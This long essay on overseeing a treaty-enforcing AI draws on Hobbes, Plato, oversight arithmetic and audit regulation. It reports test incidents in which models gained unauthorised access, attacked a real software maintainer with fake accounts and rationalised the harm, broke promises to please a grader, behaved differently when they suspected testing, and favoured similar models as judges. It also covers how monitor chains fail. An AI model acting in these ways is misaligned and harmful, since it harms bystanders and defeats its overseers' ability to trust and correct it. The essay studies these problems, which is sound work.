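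Hobbes himself supplies much of the evidence for this. He says in chapter 18 that a sovereign acts with the combined strength of all the subjects, and in chapter 21 that their duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them. In chapter 30 he adds that fear of punishment cannot hold a state together by itself, because people who think they are strong enough will treat the punishment as an act of war and resist. If this is true, even an absolute sovereign is overseen by its subjects, who need no greater power above them because they only have to stop obeying.

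Hobbes's best reply is that the subjects can't act as a judge because they are a crowd. When some of them say that the ruler has broken faith and others disagree, he points out, nobody has the authority to decide between them and they must fight it out. People with conflicting opinions get in one another's way, so a few who agree can defeat them. Disobedience may also do more damage than anyone intends. Hobbes's example is the daughters of Pelias in the Greek fable, who cut up their old father and boiled him in the hope of making him young again.

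*A Governing Convention?* uses game theory to argue that Hobbes overlooked a more peaceful possibility. In a trust game, one player hands over something of value and the other can either share the benefit or exploit the first player. The article's Irrevocable Sovereignty Game summarises Hobbes's case that rulers and subjects cannot make a contract. The article argues that this case assumes a contract is a set of promises that a third party can enforce. In its Repeatable Sovereignty Game, the subjects obey in return for satisfactory benefits, and the two sides can keep this up without a third party. The article traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume and finds hints of it in Hobbes too.

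Repetition matters because a ruler has a reason not to betray subjects who can stop cooperating afterward. A machine enforcer that nobody can shut down would put the states much closer to the irrevocable game, because they would cooperate once, when they built it, and might never have another chance to refuse.

At the start of *Leviathan*, Hobbes compares the state to an artificial man. Its joints are the magistrates and officers, and its nerves are the rewards and punishments that make them do their duty. The state's strength therefore comes from people who could withhold it. Hobbes could take this for granted because he assumed that people are similar enough in mind and body for nobody to be invulnerable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A machine enforcer might have joints that need neither reward nor punishment. If it can find a launcher, judge it illegal and destroy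 it with its own drones, no soldier or official has a chance to refuse.

The machine would still depend on people for things such as electricity, spare parts and satellite data, but this gives them a weaker hold over it than soldiers have over a ruler. A ruler's order fails as soon as the army ignores it, while a machine with a store of parts might run for months after its suppliers stopped work. Its suppliers might also be a few technicians employed by one government, and that government's support would then matter more than that of all the other states combined. A machine built to resist sabotage might also defend its power stations against people who wanted to cut its power. Goertzel's AI Nanny, with its large force of robots, might need no human help.

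States are better off than Hobbes's subjects in one respect, because they have armies, and several states together might be able to overpower the machine. An agreement that disarmed them would gradually remove that option.

Hampton's reply therefore holds only if the designers leave people something essential to do. Suppose the machine can shut down a laboratory only by asking the local electricity company to cut the laboratory's power. The company's staff can refuse, so the machine needs their cooperation much as a ruler needs an army's. This slows enforcement, and staff who can refuse an abusive order may also refuse a proper one, especially if their own government has cheated.

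### Three forms a chain can take

A chain of guards can stop at a last guard, go round in a circle or continue without end. Philosophers have long recognised the same three options for justifying beliefs. If someone keeps asking for the reason behind each reason you give, you can rely on something for which you give no further reason, repeat yourself or keep going. Foundationalists defend stopping at basic beliefs, coherentists think that beliefs can support one another, and infinitists accept an endless series of reasons.

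The pattern also appears in legal theory. *Norberto Bobbio*, an article about the Italian legal philosopher, describes a problem he never really confronted. If politics is impossible without law, but all law comes from politics, the result seems to be either a vicious circle or an infinite regress. Bobbio hinted at natural law, which would end the regress at a law that no politician had made, but this conflicted with his other views about what law is.

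Each option's appeal changes when the regress concerns guards instead of beliefs. An endless series of reasons may be tolerable if a person only has to be able to give the next one when asked. An overseer, however, has to exist, with working equipment, when the abuse happens. Stopping can be called arbitrary in both cases, but a foundationalist can point to beliefs that seem to need no support, such as the belief that one is in pain. No guard is beyond doubt in that way, so the states would have to trust the last one because of its record, its design or the little harm it could do.

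A circle is more promising for guards than for beliefs. If two claims are supported only by each other, neither gives anyone a reason to accept the other. But a council with a working switch can stop the machine no matter who is watching the council, because the switch does not get its power from the council's overseers. The states would still have to trust the members of the circle to use their powers against one another when needed, rather than join forces.

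## A last guard trusted for its character

The most direct way to end the chain is to put a guard at the top good enough to need no overseer. This answer contradicts the second premise of the regress argument, that a guard able to abuse its strength needs somebody able to stop it. Hobbes also left his sovereign unguarded, but he thought subjects should put up with even a bad one, whereas this answer depends on the guard being good.

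### Plato's guardians

Plato describes in detail in the *Republic* how a city could produce such guards. Socrates starts from the danger, posed by any enforcer, that people fierce enough to fight the city's enemies may also turn on its citizens. He wants recruits who, like a well-bred dog, are gentle with people they know and fierce with strangers.

Their education begins with the stories they hear as small children. Socrates would ban tales in which gods quarrel or heroes take bribes, because children come to resemble what they admire. Poetry, music and physical training follow, balanced to make the guardians neither soft nor savage.

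Education does not work equally well on everyone, so the city also tests its future rulers. It exposes them to labour, pain, fear and pleasure to identify those who never lose the conviction that they must do what is best for the city. Only those who pass as children, as young adults and in maturity may rule. Later in the dialogue Socrates adds years of mathematics and philosophy, then fifteen years in lesser posts, so that nobody governs before fifty.

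Guardians also give up private property. They live and eat together like soldiers in a camp, may not handle gold or silver, and receive just enough from the other citizens to last the year. Socrates says that if they owned land and money, they would become enemies of the people they were supposed to protect. They have no private families either, which removes another cause of quarrels.

The property rules suggest that Plato did not fully trust education. When Glaucon says that the guardians have already been well educated, Socrates cautions him against being too sure of it. Socrates also expects the city to decline, because its rulers will one day misjudge when to breed the next generation and so produce worse guardians. This would be an honest mistake, which good character would not have prevented.

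### Hurwicz's intervenors

Hurwicz did not expect a whole class of people to be this good. He uses the term "intervenors" for guards whose own standards rule out corruption and who can also discourage it in the guards below them, whether through legal power, money, charisma or public respect. He says that such people may be rare but do exist, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. On his reading, Glaucon assumed that all guardians were intervenors.

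Hurwicz could accept that such guards are rare because he thought self-interest might also lead people to enforce the rules. He describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials set up a sting operation and had the culprits arrested. This helped the officials' careers, so ambition was enough to make them act, whether or not they were honest. A machine enforcer with no career to advance would lack this motive, so states would depend on its character more than a city depends on a judge's.

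In Hurwicz's economic model, an intervenor needs both the power to influence others and preferences that rule out acting illegally itself. An aligned machine enforcer would be an intervenor built by engineers. The treaty would supply the power, and alignment training tries to produce the preferences. Developers also use rough counterparts of Plato's methods when they choose what a model learns from, reward the conduct they want and test each version before releasing it. Neyman's proposal for a night-watchman relies on the machine's character in this way, because it assumes that alignment will largely have succeeded.

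### What a machine has in its favour

A machine starts without many of the motives that Plato tried to suppress in his guardians. It has no children to promote, no salary to supplement and no old age to provide for. The guardians had to give up a normal life to be free of such motives, and some would presumably have resented it.

But training may give a machine motives of its own, such as a strong tendency to finish whatever task it has, and these could do as much damage as greed.

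The other advantage is that a developer can keep a fuller record of a model than anyone could have of a judge's upbringing or a police officer's work. The record can include the training data, the scoring rules, successive versions of the model and transcripts of what it did. The American AI company Anthropic used such transcripts in 2026, after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

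The same episode shows how a record can mislead. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident, which dated from January, was not discovered until August. The wider search relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models. A foreign government that accepted the result would be trusting that the company had kept complete records and that the model had read them fairly.

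### Why a good machine might not be enough

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed asking how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought Plato had misdirected political thought by asking who should rule. People naturally answer "the best" or "the wisest", which doesn't help when the rulers turn out to be neither. He observed that rulers have rarely been above average in either morals or intellect, so it is sensible to prepare for the worst ones while trying to get the best.

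Peterson and colleagues argue that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated Plato's mistake when they looked for goals that would make a superintelligence safe. They see this as an attempt to construct the perfect dictator, whereas earlier thinkers had tried to find one. Peterson and colleagues add that if people can control an advanced AI well enough to give it the right goal, they should use that control to prevent any one machine from taking over.

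A defender of the machine could answer that Popper was generalising about human rulers, whereas engineers can aim at a standard that no human ruler has met, and history does not show that they will fail. This is a fair reply to Popper's observation about rulers, but it does not answer his question. States still have to ask what they could do if the machine were not good, however likely it is to be good, and they could do very little about a last guard.

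The further argument from Peterson and colleagues is weaker, because giving one machine good aims and stopping every other machine from seizing power are different abilities. A laboratory might be able to do the first even if its rivals made the second impossible.

Even a machine that really was good would not solve the problem unless the states knew it was good. Suppose China and the United States install an enforcer that will never exceed its mandate, but the Chinese government cannot tell it apart from one with a hidden loyalty to Washington. China then has much the same reason to hide weapons or prepare an attack on the machine as it would if the loyalty were real. Each government also needs some confidence that the others trust the machine, because a frightened rival is dangerous.

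Somebody also chose the machine's values. Peterson and colleagues doubt that designers can settle what people want, or ought to want, when philosophers have disagreed about it for thousands of years. They suspect the technology will arrive before these questions are answered. They also think AI researchers are too alike to represent the range of human interests.

This objection is strongest against a machine meant to run the world. A machine that enforces a ban on one class of missile could take most of its aims from the treaty, which the parties negotiated themselves. Some choices would remain, such as how sure the machine must be before it destroys a launcher and how many bystanders it may put at risk. A complete training record would show who made those choices, but it would not make them acceptable to a government that disliked them.

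### Testing character in 2026

States that wanted a trustworthy last guard would need a way to certify one. The best recent evidence on whether anyone can do this comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

In a July 2026 exercise, UK AISI had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating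 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, the model called its targets "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. To find out whether it had misunderstood, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before it submitted the code. They gave the model the summary it had been working from, with up to sixteen added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let it continue in a simulation, where it could harm nobody. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

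After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. But when it was carrying out the task, it attacked in every run, even with all sixteen additions in place. After the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

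The gap need not mean that the models lied. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this. Either way, a state choosing an enforcer would have concluded from an interview that Mythos 5 understood the rules and cared about bystanders. This supports Plato's proposal to test guardians with ordeals.

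The model's stated reasons were also suspect. It argued, for instance, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. Järviniemi and colleagues identified fifteen kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

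An enforcer with the same habit would be dangerous, and a vow of poverty would not remove the danger. If its task were to destroy illegal launchers, it might find reasons to count a doubtful vehicle as one. An overseer who read its reasoning would find an apparently conscientious case for the strike. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. In one of the earlier incidents, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably have missed the misconduct, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

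### Newer models and the problem of the obvious test

The AISI researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clear target and outsiders that were tempting to attack, to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning for holding back when it did.

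| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
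| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, which is the reasoning a state would hope for in an enforcer.

Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models did better because they have better values or because they are better at noticing tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree on the point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If so, the developer and the government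 testers who worked with it on the same transcripts could not agree on what the good results meant, and a rival government with less access would hardly be more certain than they were.

States also cannot count on character improving with each release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than the two older OpenAI models. But in 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed that real people were at risk.

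Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence anyway, because models also say that they are in a simulation when they are not. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of the internal work it examined. The share is small, but an enforcer that mistook a real crisis for an exercise even once might do serious harm.

### Training that teaches a model to please

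A model's suspicion that it is being tested would matter less if the model valued good behavior for its own sake. But some models may learn to do whatever they expect will earn a good score. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, an automated grader assigns the scores. A model that aims to be honest and one that aims for a high score will act alike as long as the grader rewards honesty.

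To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a programming task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

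The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The difference of 78 percentage points measures how far it followed the grader against the people who built it. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of only 16 points. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

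These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe a finished product. The preference for the grader also grew less clearly on some programming tasks than on others. Højmark and colleagues point out that the usual way to correct a bad habit is to train the model on cases that expose it, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will pass those cases too. For certification, this means good marks show that the model can recognise what its examiners value, but not whether it shares those values.

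Plato's *Republic* describes a human version of this problem. Glaucon, who later calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard, tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that anyone with such a ring would do the same, because people act justly only when others can see them. A last guard has similar freedom, since nobody can check it. If a machine behaved well only because it expected a grade, the post would remove that constraint, and no test the machine recognises can recreate those conditions.

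Researchers have some ways around this that Plato lacked. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs without announcing a test, and other researchers can sometimes detect signs of reasoning about grading inside a model even when its output never mentions grading. Anthropic found such signs in about 5% of sampled episodes from Claude Opus 4.8's training, even where nothing in the prompt referred to a grader. These methods give states more evidence than a good interview would, but they are still far from providing a certificate that a suspicious government would accept.

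### Two kinds of bad news

A model can fail certification because testers have seen it misbehave or because they cannot tell why it behaves well. Mythos 5 fails for the first reason, at least on hacking tasks with its safeguards off. It attacked strangers in conditions where it could say that doing so was wrong, and no government should give the version without safeguards an enforcer's powers. A candidate for last guard should have a better record, even though the tests covered only cybersecurity and do not show how the model would handle a missile treaty.

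Opus 5.5 belongs in the second group. Nobody has shown that it is untrustworthy, and it behaved in these tests as an honest guard would. UK AISI was similarly cautious about earlier tests in which neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called the result encouraging but said it could not rule out that the models had been influenced by knowing they were being tested.

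The test also had too few runs to show that a model is reliable enough to be an enforcer. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no attempt in 300 independent runs would be about 5% (0.99^300). The result therefore does not rule out a true rate of almost 1%, even assuming that the runs were independent and the model believed they were real. At that rate, an enforcer that had to judge a thousand suspicious events a year could make several unjustified strikes.

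A last guard has nobody above it to correct a bad appointment, so the states would need strong evidence that the machine was trustworthy before appointing it. Governments can accept much weaker evidence when they appoint judges and generals, because a higher court can overturn a bad judge's rulings and a president can dismiss a general.

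## What each added layer of oversight must be trusted to do

States that cannot certify a machine as the last guard may put an overseer above it, and another above that. A new layer is worth adding if states have to take less about it on trust than they would about the machine without it. That depends on how much power the layer has and whether one flaw could defeat both it and the layers below.

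### Four kinds of trust

Suppose the parties to a missile treaty appoint a panel of experts to review each strike that a machine enforcer plans. They must trust the panel to review each strike competently, report its findings honestly, and stay independent of the machine's builders and of every government with a stake in it. If the panel can do more than report, they must also trust it not to use that power for its own purposes.

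A panel can have some of these qualities without the others, and fixing one defect rarely fixes another. For example, honest experts can miss a backdoor because they don't know how to look for it. Training would help them, but it would only make a bribed panel better at hiding what it was doing.

Overseers can also lose their independence without taking a bribe. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a monitor whom the suspect can threaten. If the authorities act whenever the monitor reports wrongdoing and never otherwise, the suspect can tell from their actions that the monitor talked, and can retaliate. An honest monitor may then keep quiet. If the authorities also investigated some cases without a report, the suspect couldn't be sure the monitor had talked.

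The less power an overseer has, the less the states need to trust it. A panel that can only report does no damage by itself. One that can veto strikes could shield a cheating state, and one that could choose the machine's targets would need as much trust as the machine. But reporting alone is not always enough. The inspectors who reported Iran to the Security Council in 2026 could not make the Council act.

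Checking can also take less skill than doing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 54,173,879 would take most people hours with pencil and paper, but anyone given 7,919 and 6,841 can multiply them to confirm the answer in a few minutes. Similarly, if the enforcer reports an illegal launcher at a certain spot, an inspector with modest training can go and look. Confirming that the machine has overlooked no launchers is much harder, because the inspector would have to repeat the whole search. A modest overseer can therefore guard against unjustified strikes better than against a machine that quietly favours one side by ignoring that side's breaches.

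### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each layer examines the evidence from scratch and misses one breach in ten. If the misses are independent, two layers together miss one breach in a hundred, and three miss one in a thousand. States could then reach almost any level of safety by adding layers.

If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats every layer at once, such as forged satellite images that they all rely on, the chance that *n* layers miss a breach becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ.

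| Layers | Breaches missed, no shared flaw | Breaches missed, 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The second layer is well worth having even with the shared flaw, but the fourth reduces the share of breaches missed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. States would do much better to make the flaw less likely. If they halved its probability from 5% to 2.5%, two layers would miss about 3.5% of breaches, a lower rate than any number of layers could achieve with the probability still at 5%.

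When each layer can block the machine, adding layers also blocks more justified measures. If every layer independently blocks one justified measure in ten, three layers will block about 27% of them. A state that wanted to weaken enforcement could do so by asking for more safeguards.

The calculation also overstates the reliability of chains in which each layer relies on reports from the one below. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, describes such a case. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. Two offices of a counter-terrorism task force had known of his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring them. The Washington office investigated him only by reading his performance reviews, which were all positive. A Senate investigation later found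 that the reviews "flatly misstated" how he had performed. Hasan had several layers of oversight, but the later ones relied on officers who had avoided the trouble of reporting him.

### Do machine overseers make the same mistakes?

The 5% figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one for machine overseers. But there is good evidence that language models make many of the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

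Choosing overseers from different companies may help less than one would hope. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

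The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not an estimate of the shared flaw in the table. A treaty panel would need to know how often both models are wrong together. Some questions also have one especially plausible wrong answer, which two models could both give even if they had nothing else in common.

A measure called error consistency comes closer to what a panel would need. It compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often they would be by chance. Two checkers that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they match in 82%. The measure is:

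(observed matches − chance matches) ÷ (1 − chance matches)

The correlation between two overseers' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and the correlation is 0.5, both will be wrong in 5.5% of cases. If every error were a missed breach, adding the second overseer would reduce misses from 10% to 5.5%, whereas independent errors would reduce them to 1%. A less accurate overseer that erred independently could therefore do better. If it missed 20% of breaches, the pair would miss only 2%.

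*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extended this measure to account for which wrong answers the models favoured and how strongly. Nine models then marked other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For instance, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct. It marked only 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models as correct, although that model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

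A model can show this bias without intending to favor related models. Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, and explain that a judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. An overseer could therefore approve a mistaken strike in good faith. Deliberate cooperation among machines would be a separate danger.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This is a problem for states, which would presumably want the most capable overseers available. Both studies used exam-style questions and models from early 2025 or before, so they do not show how similar today's models' errors would be if the models were judging satellite images. But they give states a reason to use different kinds of overseer, for example by adding human inspectors with their own sensors, and to measure how often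 overseers make the same errors before assuming they are independent.

### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. The design researcher Don Norman summarizes Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

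Adding layers of oversight can fail to make a system safer for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which a single event defeats every backup. An accident cut all of a DC-10 airliner's hydraulic lines because they ran through the same part of the fuselage. The second is shirking, since people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks.

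A new guard can also be a threat. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. In 1984, Indian officials posted extra guards at Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's home after death threats. Two of her guards assassinated her that October, and one of them was a recent addition.

It is unclear how serious these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards together then reach 84%, but five reach only 56% and six are useless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that nobody had public data to support these numbers. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the total climbs to about 92% at five guards and then declines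 slowly. With a 5% reduction, it approaches 100%. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error.

Bunn also argues that a larger guard force can cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, but one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any dangerous task. Attackers can defeat such a rule by coercing both people, as thieves did in Northern Ireland in 2004. The Northern Bank's vault would open only if two managers worked together, so the thieves kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million.

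Sagan and Bunn are both right about some kinds of guard. Sagan's argument is stronger when any one overseer can do serious harm alone, because each added overseer is another person to bribe or threaten. With ten overseers who each have a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is nearly 10%. If overseers can only report, or can act only together, a single corrupt one can do much less damage, and Bunn's argument is stronger.

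A machine would not shirk out of boredom, although the people watching it might. Overcompensation seems to be the greater worry for a machine enforcer. Governments that would never let an unsupervised machine destroy missiles might allow it if the machine had four layers of oversight. If those layers shared a flaw, the governments would have accepted a far more dangerous machine in return for very little protection.

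### Chains of weaker machines overseeing stronger ones

Human overseers may eventually be unable to follow what an advanced enforcer is doing. One proposal is to have people oversee a modest AI system, which oversees a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the enforcer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tried to catch or stop the other, which they called Houdini. They rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the ratings:

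chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard with a rating 400 points lower than Houdini's should win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then worked out how each side's rating in a game rises with a model's general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard. They used this to calculate the odds of success for a chain that starts 400 points of general ability below the machine it must finally control. The table gives their estimates for the best number of steps in each game.

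| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help other players identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than the others, because a judge who guesses would be right half the time. All four estimates would be unacceptable for a weapon.

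In the earlier arithmetic, every layer examined the same evidence, and only one had to catch the breach. In this chain, each machine must correctly vouch for the next, so a single failure makes every layer above it unreliable. If three overseers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they miss one breach in a thousand when they all check the same evidence. When each vouches for the next, the chance that all three are right is only 73%.

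Extra steps can still help, because each overseer then faces a machine only slightly stronger than itself. For some combinations of ratings, the best chain raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. But extra steps help only if the overseer has the advantage when both sides are equally able. Otherwise each step gives the deceiver another opportunity, and a single step is best.

Encouragingly, as models became more capable, they improved faster at detecting deception in Mafia than at deceiving. More capable judges also did better in Debate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than inspectors, but only because stronger attackers produced working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

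Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the results for chains from them. They told the models to deceive, which may differ from deception learned in training, and they used models such as GPT-4o that are far weaker than today's. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 system would perform. But in any such chain, the chances of success at each step still multiply, including when the steps happen over time. If an enforcer like Neyman's watchman builds its own successors, and each handover has a 5% chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance that the states still have a faithful machine falls below half after fourteen handovers.

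### From company accounts to Congress

A chain of human overseers checks company accounts in the United States and publishes some of its results. A listed company's managers draw up the accounts, and an outside audit firm examines them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's members and controls its budget. Congress oversees the SEC, and voters elect Congress.

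Each added layer of oversight examines less of what happens at the bottom. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 64 audits by each of the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. It chose most because they looked risky and some at random. Investors therefore rely on the PCAOB to choose the right audits and judge them properly. For the audits it doesn't inspect, they count on the prospect of an inspection to keep auditors careful.

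The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, as Ho and Flook report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
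| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These failures mean that the auditor lacked good enough grounds for vouching for the accounts. The accounts themselves need not have been wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. The four largest firms' combined failure rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Auditors of brokerage firms did much worse, with the PCAOB finding faults in 66% of the audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

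EY credits its improvement to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's blog, suggests that the PCAOB or the SEC may instead have removed findings after the firms complained. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The post puts the odds of so large a fall happening by chance at one in 14,000, and says earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%.

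The post describes this as speculation. The law keeps the firms' objections and the board's deliberations secret, so outsiders cannot tell better auditing from weaker inspection. Better audits would explain why the smaller firms' rates also fell sharply, but a more lenient regulator could explain it too. The post suggests that the audited companies' audit committees or Congress could ask to see the draft reports.

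A layer's strength also depends on who runs it. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, one chair's three and a half years in office account for 76% of the total monetary penalties the PCAOB has ever imposed for auditing violations. A treaty body's legal powers would likewise be a poor guide to how it would behave after a change of leadership.

A firm can corrupt the layer of oversight above it, as KPMG did with the PCAOB, which inspects its audits. From 2015 KPMG hired people from the PCAOB. They and a contact still working there gave it confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Senior staff then had colleagues review and revise the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came to light in 2017, after a KPMG partner who had been warned of an inspection reported it. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50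 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

Even entirely honest and competent inspectors could have reached the wrong conclusion about KPMG. An overseer can judge the rest from a sample only if those being overseen don't know which cases are in it. A machine enforcer would not need to hire anyone to find out. If it could recognise the cases its overseers were likely to review, it could handle those correctly and treat the others differently, much as a model might behave well only in tests it can recognise.

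### Auditors for AI companies

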